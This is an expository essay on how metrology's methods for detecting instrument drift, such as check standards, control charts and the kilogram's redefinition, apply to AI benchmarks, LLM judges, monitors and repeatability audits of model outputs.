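# Anchoring AI Evaluation and Monitoring to Fixed References: What Metrology's Treatment of Drift Offers

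## How metrology detects and corrects drift

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Much of its daily work is finding out whether a reading changed because the object being measured changed or because the instrument did. Metrologists call a change in the instrument drift. To detect it, they regularly re-measure objects of known value and keep written records that connect each reading to a common reference. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar question when a system's score changes from one month to the next.

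In AI testing, a benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When no simple rule works, testers often use an LLM judge, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) that scores an AI system's output. A monitor is a model or program that reads a deployed AI system's activity and scores it or raises an alarm. A snapshot is one dated version of a model as its provider serves it.

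### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrologists take their definitions from OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), usually called the VIM. It defines the measurand as the quantity that somebody intends to measure. If an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but the workshop is at 23 °C, even a perfect ruler gives the length at 23 °C, which is not the measurand. The engineer has to correct for three degrees of expansion. Measuring can also change the quantity itself. A voltmeter that draws current lowers the voltage of the battery under test, so the reading is lower than the battery's voltage without the meter connected. The VIM calls for a correction here too, which is only possible if someone knows the size of the disturbance.

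Now suppose the engineer never stated a temperature. A one-metre steel rod grows by roughly 0.035 mm between 20 and 23 °C, so "the length of the rod" covers a range of values, and a finer ruler will not narrow it. This is definitional uncertainty, which comes from not fully specifying the measurand. It is the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of that measurand, and only a fuller definition can lower it.

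Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured, given the available information. Metrologists often state it as a standard deviation. One of the VIM's examples is a one-kilogram standard with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram). An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every known source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and the combined uncertainty.

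Calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference of known value and stated uncertainty, and using the result to interpret later readings. If a kitchen scale shows 1,005 g under a 1,000 g weight, it reads 5 g high near one kilogram, and the cook can subtract 5 g from later readings in that range. Adjustment, by contrast, changes the instrument itself, for example by turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 g. According to *adjustment of a measuring system*, an online entry from JCGM, the joint committee behind the VIM, calibration must come before adjustment, and an instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. A laboratory that adjusts first and records nothing loses the evidence of how far the instrument had drifted, and can no longer correct the results it issued since the previous calibration.

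Instrumental drift, in the VIM's sense, is a continuous or stepwise change in readings over time caused by changes in the instrument. The definition excludes changes in the measured quantity and in any recognised outside influence, so a micrometer that reads differently because the room is hot has not drifted. In AI work, people also use "drift" for changes in the system under test, which is close to the opposite meaning. A report of drift is therefore hard to interpret if readers don't know what drifted.

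A reference standard is the object, procedure or labelled data whose value one takes as given when calibrating an instrument. (English also uses "standard" for rulebooks, while French calls the reference an *étalon* and the document a *norme*.) That value came from an earlier calibration against a better reference. A traceability chain is the unbroken, documented series of such calibrations linking a reading to a reference. A shop scale's reading, for example, might trace to an inspector's weights, then to a national laboratory and finally to the kilogram. Each link adds uncertainty. The VIM requires the record to include the date on which the laboratory used the reference. It also cautions that an unbroken chain doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

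All of this applies to quantities, meaning properties that come in larger and smaller amounts. The 2012 text excludes nominal properties, such as the colour of a paint sample, from measurement. That may change, because the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties that includes counterparts of calibration and traceability.

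The VIM also defines two results as compatible if the difference between them is smaller than some chosen multiple of the uncertainty of that difference. When results for a supposedly constant measurand are incompatible, either one of the measurements was wrong (an understated uncertainty counts as wrong) or the quantity changed. The rule doesn't show which, so to find out, a laboratory needs an item whose value it has good reason to think has not changed.

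### Check standards and control charts

A check standard is a stable object that a laboratory measures repeatedly to see whether its measurement process has changed. *Measurement Assurance Programs* (Croarkin, 1985) traces the practice at the US National Bureau of Standards to a 1926 publication, which describes a one-gram weight whose mass the staff determined "just as though it were an unknown weight". Because they already knew its mass, a wrong result pointed to a fault in that day's work. In the 1960s, the bureau's statisticians began using the whole series of repeated measurements to describe the measurement process by its average and scatter.

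The bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes a statistics handbook. Its section *How are bias and variability controlled?* requires a check standard to be stable, continuously available, and of the same type and geometry as the items in the ordinary workload. Croarkin describes a case from chip-making that shows why the last condition matters. Manufacturers needed to measure the width of fine chromium lines, but they calibrated their microscopes on a ruler-like scale, which gives the distance from the left edge of one line to the left edge of the next. If a microscope places every edge too far outward, the error cancels between two left edges, but it counts twice in a width, which runs from a left edge to a right edge. Microscopes correctly calibrated for spacing could therefore measure widths wrongly, and a study across several laboratories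 confirmed this. Calibrating with a line of known width made the error negligible.

Independence is the other main requirement. NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for a Process Measurement Assurance Program* (2019) requires the check standard's value to come from a different reference than the one it will monitor. If it monitors a reference standard, staff should use it less than a quarter as often as that standard, so that it wears less.

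The tool for reading the results is the control chart, a plot of check-standard measurements in time order with limits drawn around their average. Take a laboratory that calibrates customers' 100 g weights by comparing them with its own 100 g reference weight. It also owns a 100 g check weight, which it weighs in the same way. Over thirty days the check weight has averaged 100.002 g with a standard deviation, s, of 0.003 g. The limits then follow from NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Control Charts for Calibration of Mass Standards* (2019):

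| Line on the chart | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper action limit | average + 3s | 100.011 g |
| Upper warning limit | average + 2s | 100.008 g |
| Central line | average | 100.002 g |
| Lower warning limit | average − 2s | 99.996 g |
| Lower action limit | average − 3s | 99.993 g |

One morning the check weight reads 100.011 g, exactly on the action limit. If nothing has changed and the readings follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 22 falls outside the warning limits, but only about three in a thousand land this far out, so the reading is a signal that something may have changed. Because it does not exceed the action limit, the milder of NIST's two procedures applies. Staff look for an arithmetic slip and, if they find none, weigh the check weight again. If the second reading is inside the warning limits, no further action is needed. If it is outside, the laboratory rejects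 everything it has measured since the last good check, looks for the cause, and accepts no new data until two successive checks fall within the warning limits. When a reading is beyond the action limit and the arithmetic is right, the laboratory rejects those measurements without a second weighing.

NIST also treats certain patterns of readings within the limits as warnings, including six in a row trending the same way and eight in a row on one side of the average. For example, eight readings between 100.003 and 100.005 g would each be within the limits, but in a stable process the chance that eight given readings all fall on the same side of the average is 1 in 128.

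Everything here depends on the value of s, and the easy way to get it is the wrong way. Weighing the check weight six times in one morning measures the short-term precision of the balance. It misses what differs between one day and the next, such as room conditions and handling, and NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization* notes that with very precise instruments this day-to-day variation is often the larger of the two. The limits should therefore come from the scatter of daily averages. NIST's *Analysis* gives the formula, for K days with daily averages Ȳₖ and an overall average Ȳ:

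s = √[ Σ (Ȳₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) ]

If readings within one morning scatter by only 0.001 g but daily averages scatter by 0.003 g, warning limits based on the smaller figure would be 100.000 and 100.004 g, and about half of all ordinary days would set off an alarm. For this reason, NIST's procedure requires each starting measurement to be made on a different day. It sets a minimum of seven measurements and calls for 25 to 30 before anyone uses the chart for statistical decisions.

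If a laboratory recalculates its control limits after every reading, slow drift shifts the limits along with the readings, and the chart may never signal it. To avoid this, NIST keeps the limits fixed and revises them only at scheduled reviews, after a statistical test has shown that the new data agree with the old.

The plain chart described so far, known as a Shewhart chart, is good at catching large changes and slow to catch small ones. If the true average in the example moved up by one standard deviation, to 100.005 g, a reading would pass an action limit only about once in 44 tries. For small shifts the handbook recommends a chart of the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which blends each new reading with all the earlier ones and gives older readings less and less weight:

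Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the new reading, Eₜ is the running average and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the running average scatters a third as much as single readings, so its limits can be three times as tight. The same shift typically shows up after about ten readings, but the chart is harder to set up.

Neither kind of chart can show that the measurements were right to begin with. A process that has read 0.02 g high since its first day produces a steady line. To find this error, the laboratory needs to compare its own average for the check weight with an outside value from a better and preferably independent calibration.

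### Three explanations for a lasting shift

Suppose the repeat weighing and the following weeks' checks also give 100.011 g. The readings have then settled 0.009 g above the check weight's old average. NIST's handbook lists three possible explanations for a shift that persists at a constant level.

The laboratory finds the mass of the check weight by comparing it with its reference weight, so the check weight may appear 0.009 g heavier because a chip has taken 0.009 g off the reference. The check weight itself may also have changed, for instance by picking up 0.009 g of grime. Or the procedure may have changed in a way that violates its own assumptions, for instance because technicians have stopped letting the weights reach room temperature or new software applies the wrong correction for the buoyancy of air.

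The balance is not on this list because when a laboratory compares two weights on the same balance, a constant offset affects both equally and drops out of the difference. A badly worn balance increases the scatter of the readings, and the handbook gives separate causes for that, including lost control of the environment and changed handling. When people take readings directly from an instrument, without comparing the item to a reference, the offset does not cancel and the instrument becomes a fourth candidate.

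All of these explanations would produce the same point on the chart, so telling them apart requires other evidence. The easiest source is a second check weight with its own independent calibration. If it still gives its old value, the first check weight has changed. If both have risen by 0.009 g, the fault almost certainly lies in the reference or the measurement procedure. A higher-level laboratory can then recalibrate the reference. A lower value would show that the reference has changed, while an unchanged value would point to the procedure. Records can be just as useful, because NIST's list of causes for sudden shifts includes many mundane events, such as swapped weights, unvalidated software, new calibration values that nobody entered, and a calibration provider cleaning the weights. NIST's procedure recommends checking whether the shift matches, in direction and size, any recent change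 in the standards' calibrated values.

The diagnosis matters because it determines whether past certificates need correcting. If the reference lost mass, every certificate issued since then gives a mass that is 0.009 g too high, and the laboratory owes its customers a correction. If only the check weight gained mass, the certificates were right, and changing them would introduce a 0.009 g error.

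### The kilogram that could not be checked

The reference at the top of a traceability chain cannot be checked by sending it to a higher laboratory. From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it in a safe near Paris with its six official copies. This definition was attractive because, as Croarkin explains, there is no gap between a definition and an object when the object is the definition.

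On the rare occasions when the bureau weighed the copies against the prototype, the copies seemed to be getting heavier. Over about a century the gap grew to roughly 50 µg, or five parts in a hundred million. A picture caption credited to BIPM, EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, reads, "No one really knows why."

The weighings could not show which artefact had changed, because comparing a copy with the prototype gives only d, the copy's mass minus the prototype's. If d has grown by 50 µg, the copy may have gained 50 µg, the prototype may have lost 50 µg, or both may have changed. If both gained the same amount, d stays the same and the weighing does not detect the change. The definition of the kilogram did not help either, since it fixed the prototype's mass at exactly one kilogram even if the prototype gained or lost material. If the prototype lost 50 µg, the mass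 of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have risen.

When several copies change in the same direction relative to one prototype, the prototype has probably drifted, provided that the copies change independently. But the copies share an alloy and a safe, so they may change together. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that in the last major weighing, in 2014, cleaning and washing removed 16.8 µg from the prototype and an average of 15 µg from all seven cylinders, with a standard deviation of only 2 µg. Every cylinder had therefore carried a surface layer of about 15 µg, and comparisons within the group would have missed nearly all of it.

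The same campaign did not confirm the earlier trend of divergence. The differences between the prototype and its six copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg since the previous weighings, in 1988–1992. All seven had spent those two decades unused in the safe, which is consistent with use or cleaning having caused the earlier changes but does not prove it.

BIPM's working standards had also drifted, with more practical consequences. BIPM had used them to calibrate other countries' standards between the two campaigns, and in 2014 every working standard was lighter than at its last calibration against the prototype. The unit of mass that BIPM had been passing on was off by 35 µg. For an ordinary laboratory this would be a routine finding, the first of NIST's three explanations. BIPM detected the drift because it could still compare the working standards with the prototype, which was higher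 in the calibration chain.

On 20 May 2019, the metal cylinder stopped defining the kilogram. The definition now uses a fixed numerical value for the Planck constant, a constant of nature from quantum physics, and any laboratory with the right equipment can realise the kilogram without a weighing in Paris. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes the two main methods. A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force whose size depends on the Planck constant through quantum electrical standards. The other method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of very pure silicon-28. The two methods rely on quite different physics, so they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, a safeguard the seven platinum-iridium cylinders did not provide.

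The kilogram's definition can no longer drift, but the equipment that puts it into practice still can, and results from different machines do not yet agree well enough for any one machine to be relied on alone. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports on the third comparison since the redefinition, in which ten institutes calibrated one-kilogram standards by their own methods and sent them to BIPM to be weighed against one another. Until the agreement is satisfactory, every country uses a consensus value drawn from the last three comparisons. Since 1 March 2026 that value has been 12 µg below the old scale, so a mass that traces back to the metal prototype as exactly one kilogram now counts as one kilogram minus 12 µg. The previous consensus value was 5 µg higher, so the practical scale has moved despite the fixed definition.

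The consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. BIPM puts the typical uncertainty of its own calibrations at 5 µg relative to the old prototype and 21 µg relative to the consensus value. The smaller figure leaves out any change in the prototype's mass, because the old definition fixed that mass at exactly one kilogram.

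## The case for treating AI tests as measuring instruments

A calibration laboratory reports the uncertainty of any mass it measures, but AI researchers often publish benchmark scores without an uncertainty. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argued that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, so anyone who uses one to compare two systems should know how small a difference it can detect.

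### The precision of a word-similarity test

Their example was WS353, a widely used test of whether a program can estimate how similar two words are. Its makers asked 13 to 16 people to rate each of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10, and averaged the ratings. A program rates the same pairs, and its score is usually the rank correlation between its ratings and the human averages. The correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

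Raters disagreed a lot, and their scores for a typical pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. "Precedent" and "antecedent" averaged 6.04, but some raters gave the pair 9.5 and others 0. To find the smallest difference that WS353 can detect, Welty and colleagues showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair's words were more alike. The answers matched the original averages 95% of the time only when those averages were at least 1.8 points apart. About 46% of the gaps between word pairs in WS353 are smaller than that, which makes much of the ranking that programs have to reproduce uncertain.

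Welty and colleagues then re-examined four published systems, two of which their developers had presented as improvements on the other two. They also collected the human ratings twice more and scored the systems against each new set.

| Score against | ESA | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR+TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| First re-run | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
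| Second re-run | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 |

To test whether the differences on the original ratings were meaningful, they scored each system against every original rater separately. The systems' mean scores now ranged only from 0.498 to 0.562, while each system's score varied between raters with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13. Significance tests on all six pairs of systems gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, so equally good systems could easily differ by this much. They concluded that WS353 cannot distinguish the four systems.

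That conclusion is probably too strong. The tests appear to treat each system's scores as coming from a separate group of raters, but all four systems were scored against the same people's ratings. A rater with eccentric opinions lowers every system's score, and a paired comparison would cancel this out, just as comparing two weights on one balance cancels the balance's offset. The systems also finished in the same order in both re-runs, which suggests that their order did not depend on who did the rating. All three rounds used the same words, so a different word list might still change the order. Welty and colleagues also expected the systems to look more alike after leaving out the gaps too small for WS353 to resolve, but this did not happen.

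The re-runs give firmer support to a different warning, that scores may not be comparable when the raters have changed. ESA, the weakest system, scored 0.739 on the original ratings, while CLEAR+TSA, the strongest, scored 0.670 on the second re-run. Anyone who compared those two scores without knowing about the change would wrongly pick ESA.

Later writers have used the word "metrology" for different projects. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, called for a new discipline of "model metrology". They compared AI testing to early microscopy, when scientists built their own instruments, and wanted a separate profession of test builders. But they distrusted fixed test sets, which models can memorise, and preferred tests that generate new cases for a particular job. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline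 did not offer. A tester could have a second model play many kinds of difficult customer, then check the chatbot's replies against the airline's written rules, which would stay fixed while the questions changed. Changing the questions makes memorising harder, but it gives up the check standard, so a lower score might only mean that this month's questions were harder.

### Object, instrument and reference

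The parts of an AI evaluation correspond roughly to those of a weighing.

| Role | In a mass laboratory | In an AI evaluation | How it might change in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The customer's weight | The AI system under test | The provider releases a new snapshot |
| Instrument | The balance | The LLM judge or scoring code | Someone updates the judge or edits its instructions |
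| Reference | The reference weight | Human labels or a written specification | Staff relabel the items or rewrite the specification |

Suppose an airline uses an LLM judge to check its chatbot every month, and the share of replies it rates acceptable falls from 90% to 84%. The chatbot may have got worse, or a new version of the judge may be stricter. The airline may also have tightened its refund policy, making some replies wrong that were right last month. The score would look the same in each case. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a system relying on the judge to detect faults may report a fault in the chatbot with high confidence when only the judge has changed.

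In practice, the roles of instrument and reference can overlap. Welty and colleagues called the whole benchmark an instrument, but compared the human ratings inside it to the original metre bar, which was a reference. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish annotators, who label the test items beforehand, from evaluators, who assess what the system produces. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can be a few lines of code, which are unlikely to drift, so the labels deserve most of the scrutiny. An LLM judge, however, is a complicated system that its provider can replace. If no human labels exist, the judge serves as both instrument and reference, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the testers then have no anchor for detecting that it has drifted.

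The same system can also be an instrument for one person and the object being measured for another. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, treat a medical AI system as the instrument and the patient's condition as what it measures. Cases with known answers serve as calibration standards, and regular re-testing counts as recalibration. When a hospital evaluates that system, the system becomes the object. Likewise, a monitor is an instrument while it watches an AI agent and an object while somebody tests it on labelled records.

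The clinical proposal so far only lists things to measure, without experiments to show that these measures work. It also uses "calibration error" in a sense common in machine learning, to mean the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A judge could be well calibrated in this sense and still grade more strictly than it did last month.

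### What the borrowed tools presuppose

Metrology's tools work well in a mass laboratory partly because the measurand is defined, the reference is independent of the object being weighed, differences on the scale have meaning, and weighing leaves the object unchanged. AI evaluations vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

The measurand is clearer for some AI systems than for others. Mari (2026), in a measurement scientist's slides titled *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, gives spam filters as a case where testers know what they want to measure and have labels to compare results with. The target is less clear for translation and summarising, and for chatbots there may be no shared criteria for a good answer. Even a test that seems precise can have an unclear measurand. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's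 AI centre, observe that people claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or did not define it. In metrological terms, such benchmarks have a large definitional uncertainty, which adding more questions will not reduce.

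References are scarce too. In October 2024 Agnès Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at the French metrology laboratory LNE, addressed the directors of national metrology institutes at a BIPM workshop. In her slides for *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology* (Delaborde, 2024), she went through the principles of metrology and asked how each would apply to AI. She noted that AI researchers have metrics that are widely accepted, but no units of measurement. She asked how anyone would calibrate a software test bench, and which reference methods a traceability chain could lead to. Under certification, she listed "missing reference values and methods" as a problem.

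Some tasks have usable references. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes Gaia2, a test that compares an AI agent's actions with a human-annotated record of the correct ones, without an LLM judge. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its checker had 0.99 precision and 0.95 recall. When testers use a judge, Carro and colleagues advise against choosing one from the same family as the system under test, since models tend to rate their own output more highly. If the system, the judge and the labels all came from one family, they could share an error and still agree, much as the platinum-iridium kilograms agreed while carrying the same surface layer.

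The condition about scales is easier to overlook. A control chart uses averages and standard deviations, so it assumes that a 0.005 g difference means the same everywhere on the chart. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes leaderboards as ordinal, meaning that they show which model is better but not by how much. Going from 85% to 95% on a test takes the same number of extra correct answers as going from 50% to 60%, but it may take a much larger gain in ability if the remaining questions are harder. A tester can still chart the number of correct answers to see whether something changed, but the size of the change doesn't measure how much ability changed.

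Scales also limit which errors a tester can correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can differ from the old one. It may shift all scores up or down, rank the same items in a different order, or give nearly everything the same score. A correction will fix the first, as it does for the kitchen scale that reads 5 g high. If the order has changed, the tester has to score everything again, because two items with the same old score may now have different ones, and no correction to the old scores can reproduce that difference. The tester should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

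Asking an AI model a question does not by itself change its stored parameters, whereas handling a steel weight wears it. But developers can train later versions of the model on the questions, which Mari calls the "learn to test" effect, and the score may then rise more than the ability does. The effect of training on a test is much harder to calculate than a voltmeter's effect on a battery's voltage, which engineers can correct for because they can calculate how much current the meter draws.

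### The rival model from social science

Some researchers think AI evaluators should learn from social scientists instead. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts measuring a person's height with measuring their socioeconomic status. If a ruler is unbiased, repeated measurements of height average out to the true value. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from evidence such as income and education, using assumptions that may be wrong. The paper gives an example from the British benefits system, which totalled claimants' wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The payments and the addition were correct, so checking them against a reference would not have revealed the mistake.

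They also argue that people hold conflicting ideas of fairness, and that disputes over which formula measures it are really disputes about values. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI. They say AI researchers tend to jump straight from a vague idea to a test. They recommend writing an explicit definition, then building the instrument, then looking for several kinds of evidence that the results are valid.

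To measure text that demeans social groups, for instance, testers might choose particular groups, list patterns such as comparing people to animals, and have annotators count them. The counts should agree with other validated measures of demeaning text and should not simply track negative language in general. Social scientists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 AI benchmarks. Members of the groups might also object that the list leaves something out, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". A judge could agree perfectly with labels based on the incomplete list for years without anyone noticing the omission.

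Wallach and colleagues therefore argue that checking an instrument against labelled data is not enough. Abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts, and a set of labels is not valid just because it is widely used. This is a serious objection to treating labels like reference weights. Welty and colleagues had already accepted part of it in 2019, when they wrote that psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, has a better-developed account of validity than metrology.

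But whether a judge has changed since last month is a narrower question. Suppose the judge scores "helpfulness", and nobody agrees on what that means. A tester can keep 200 old replies and have the judge score them again each month under the same conditions. If June's scores are lower than May's by more than the judge's usual variation, the judge has changed, however helpfulness should be defined. A control chart in a mass laboratory works the same way, and can reveal a change even in a process that has been wrong from the start. If experts validated the judge in January, their evidence would not show whether the version that replaced it in June scores replies differently.

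Social scientists have a related idea, test-retest reliability, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as how stable scores are over time. But if scores for a changing AI system are unstable, the tester still needs a fixed item to find out whether the system or the judge changed. Perrier argues for using metrology for hardware signals such as power use, and methods closer to psychometrics for behaviour such as scheming. That gives metrology too small a role, since the 200 replies are a check on how a judge scores behaviour. Maul, Mari and Wilson (2019), in *Intersubjectivity of measurement across the sciences*, likewise hold that non-physical measurements can be traceable to references.

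The two questions are hard to separate over long periods because human judgements change. When Welty and colleagues repeated the WS353 survey, the average similarity rating for "Arafat" and "peace" had fallen from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the other large changes involved named people or things, some of which had changed or faded from public attention. Testers can keep the original ratings as a stable reference for what an earlier group of people thought. If they replace the ratings to measure agreement with current opinion, they need to score the same systems against both sets before comparing new results with old ones.

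## Audits that repeat identical requests

A tester who has a judge rescore 200 old replies each month needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. This variation is the judge's noise floor, and the tester cannot interpret smaller differences. To measure it, the tester sends the same request to the same model several times and compares the answers. The best-known early audit instead compared versions released months apart.

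### A prime-number test with only one right answer

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first version, 500 of the questions asked whether a number such as 17077 was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

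But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper, reports a retest with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. The models sometimes listed the divisors to try but usually didn't try them. The main change between versions was in the default guess.

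A model that always answers "prime" gets 100% on a test made only of primes, and one that always answers "composite" gets 0%, though neither can tell the two apart. If half the numbers were composite, both would score 50%. That would be a fairer measure of ability, but the total would not change if a model went from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite". Check items should therefore include cases where each likely default answer is wrong, and testers should chart the score for each kind of item separately.

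The paper's coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The test did not measure whether the code inside the marks was correct. In both tests the behaviour had changed in a way that could have broken software built on the old answers, but the test items could not show what kind of change it was.

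*ChatLog* (2023) describes more frequent testing, in which ChatGPT is asked the same questions every day and every month. To interpret a difference between Monday's and Tuesday's answers, the tester still needs to know how much two sets of answers from Monday would have differed.

### Two failed tests of one snapshot

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, came across this problem while trying to test whether one model could read another's unfinished arithmetic and predict whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered the work, fixing their methods and pass marks before collecting the data, and required the observing model to give repeatable readings. It failed this requirement in both campaigns, so they never tested their original question.

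In the first campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The observer, a dated snapshot of the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Plus, read part of each solution and estimated the probability that it would end correctly. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session and compared the observer's original and repeat rankings of each set of four solutions. They required a median rank correlation of 0.90 and got 0.400. The probabilities themselves changed by a median of only 0.007, within the limit of 0.03.

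Both results are possible because the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems, all four were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was typically about 0.0000000003, while repeat readings varied by thousandths. Four practically identical weights on a good balance would also give readings that repeat closely and an order that keeps changing. Taking more readings would not have helped much. In a simulation of up to 748,000 calls, the observer failed the ranking test in all 500 runs, because averaging cannot separate exact ties.

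For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang had the same snapshot act as a judge and rank ten solutions at a time. They sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and resent exactly the same bytes. The rankings were identical for 78% of the requests, below the 99% they required. Every request succeeded, and all the details they recorded about the service, including the model name, were the same on both days.

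Comparing whole rankings magnifies small changes, because a ranking of ten items counts as different even if only two neighbours swap places. Ten items form 45 pairs, and across the 100 replays, 4,436 of 4,500 pairs (98.6%) kept their order. The other 64 pairs changed 22 rankings, 11 of them by a single swap. The judge's top choice stayed the same in 95 replays. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the results could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing in advance the measure that matches the intended use. If only the winner matters, the tester should count changes of winner.

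The two campaigns made 52,988 request attempts, including whole batches that failed, such as 1,817 attempts that the provider refused. The results come from much smaller samples. The 0.400 result comes from 31 groups of four solutions, and the 78% comes from 100 pairs of requests. If those pairs were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from about 69% to 85%, a wide range but all of it far below 99%.

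### Same-day repeats and other providers

Zhu and Zhang at first called the second failure "overnight drift". To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds from the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests, and two rounds from different days did so for 80.0%. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Waiting overnight had made no measurable difference, and without the same-day rounds they might have blamed the provider for changing something. Same-day agreement did vary between days, from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing they recorded beforehand distinguished the least stable day.

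They then tested models from four providers. Median same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral. Agreement between days was within half a percentage point of the same-day figure for each provider. These figures do not show which model judges best.

Some providers attach a "fingerprint" to each reply, a code that is supposed to identify the system configuration that produced it. Here, the fingerprints did not explain why repeated requests got different replies. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often than the rest. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same even when its rankings changed, which happened in about 12% of repeats.

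Repeatability also doesn't establish what a ranking measures. In another follow-up, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge lists with one correct solution and nine containing planted errors of known size. Depending on the size of the error, the judge placed the correct solution above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons. Bigger errors were not reliably easier to spot, so the rankings did not measure how wrong an answer was. For one type of error, the judge preferred solutions with the largest errors to the correct one in two thirds of comparisons, though there were only 36.

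### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, which Zhu and Zhang used, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Identical requests should then produce identical text, but often they don't, for reasons that build on each other:

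1. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect the result. An online summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme case. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
2. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, which makes better use of the hardware. The size of a batch depends on how busy the service is.
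3. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums into parts. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, they choose how to split a sum according to the size of the input, so a different batch can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.
4. The scores then change by tiny amounts. Usually the same token still wins, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that when two tokens are almost tied, the other one can come out ahead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may diverge.

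In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that nearly all LLM services give inconsistent answers to identical requests mainly because their load varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers had mostly blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the company's argument, a kernel can give exactly the same result every time for the same batch, but the user can't control which batch a request joins. Mixture-of-experts models have a further weakness. Each token passes through only some parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that other users' tokens can affect which parts those are.

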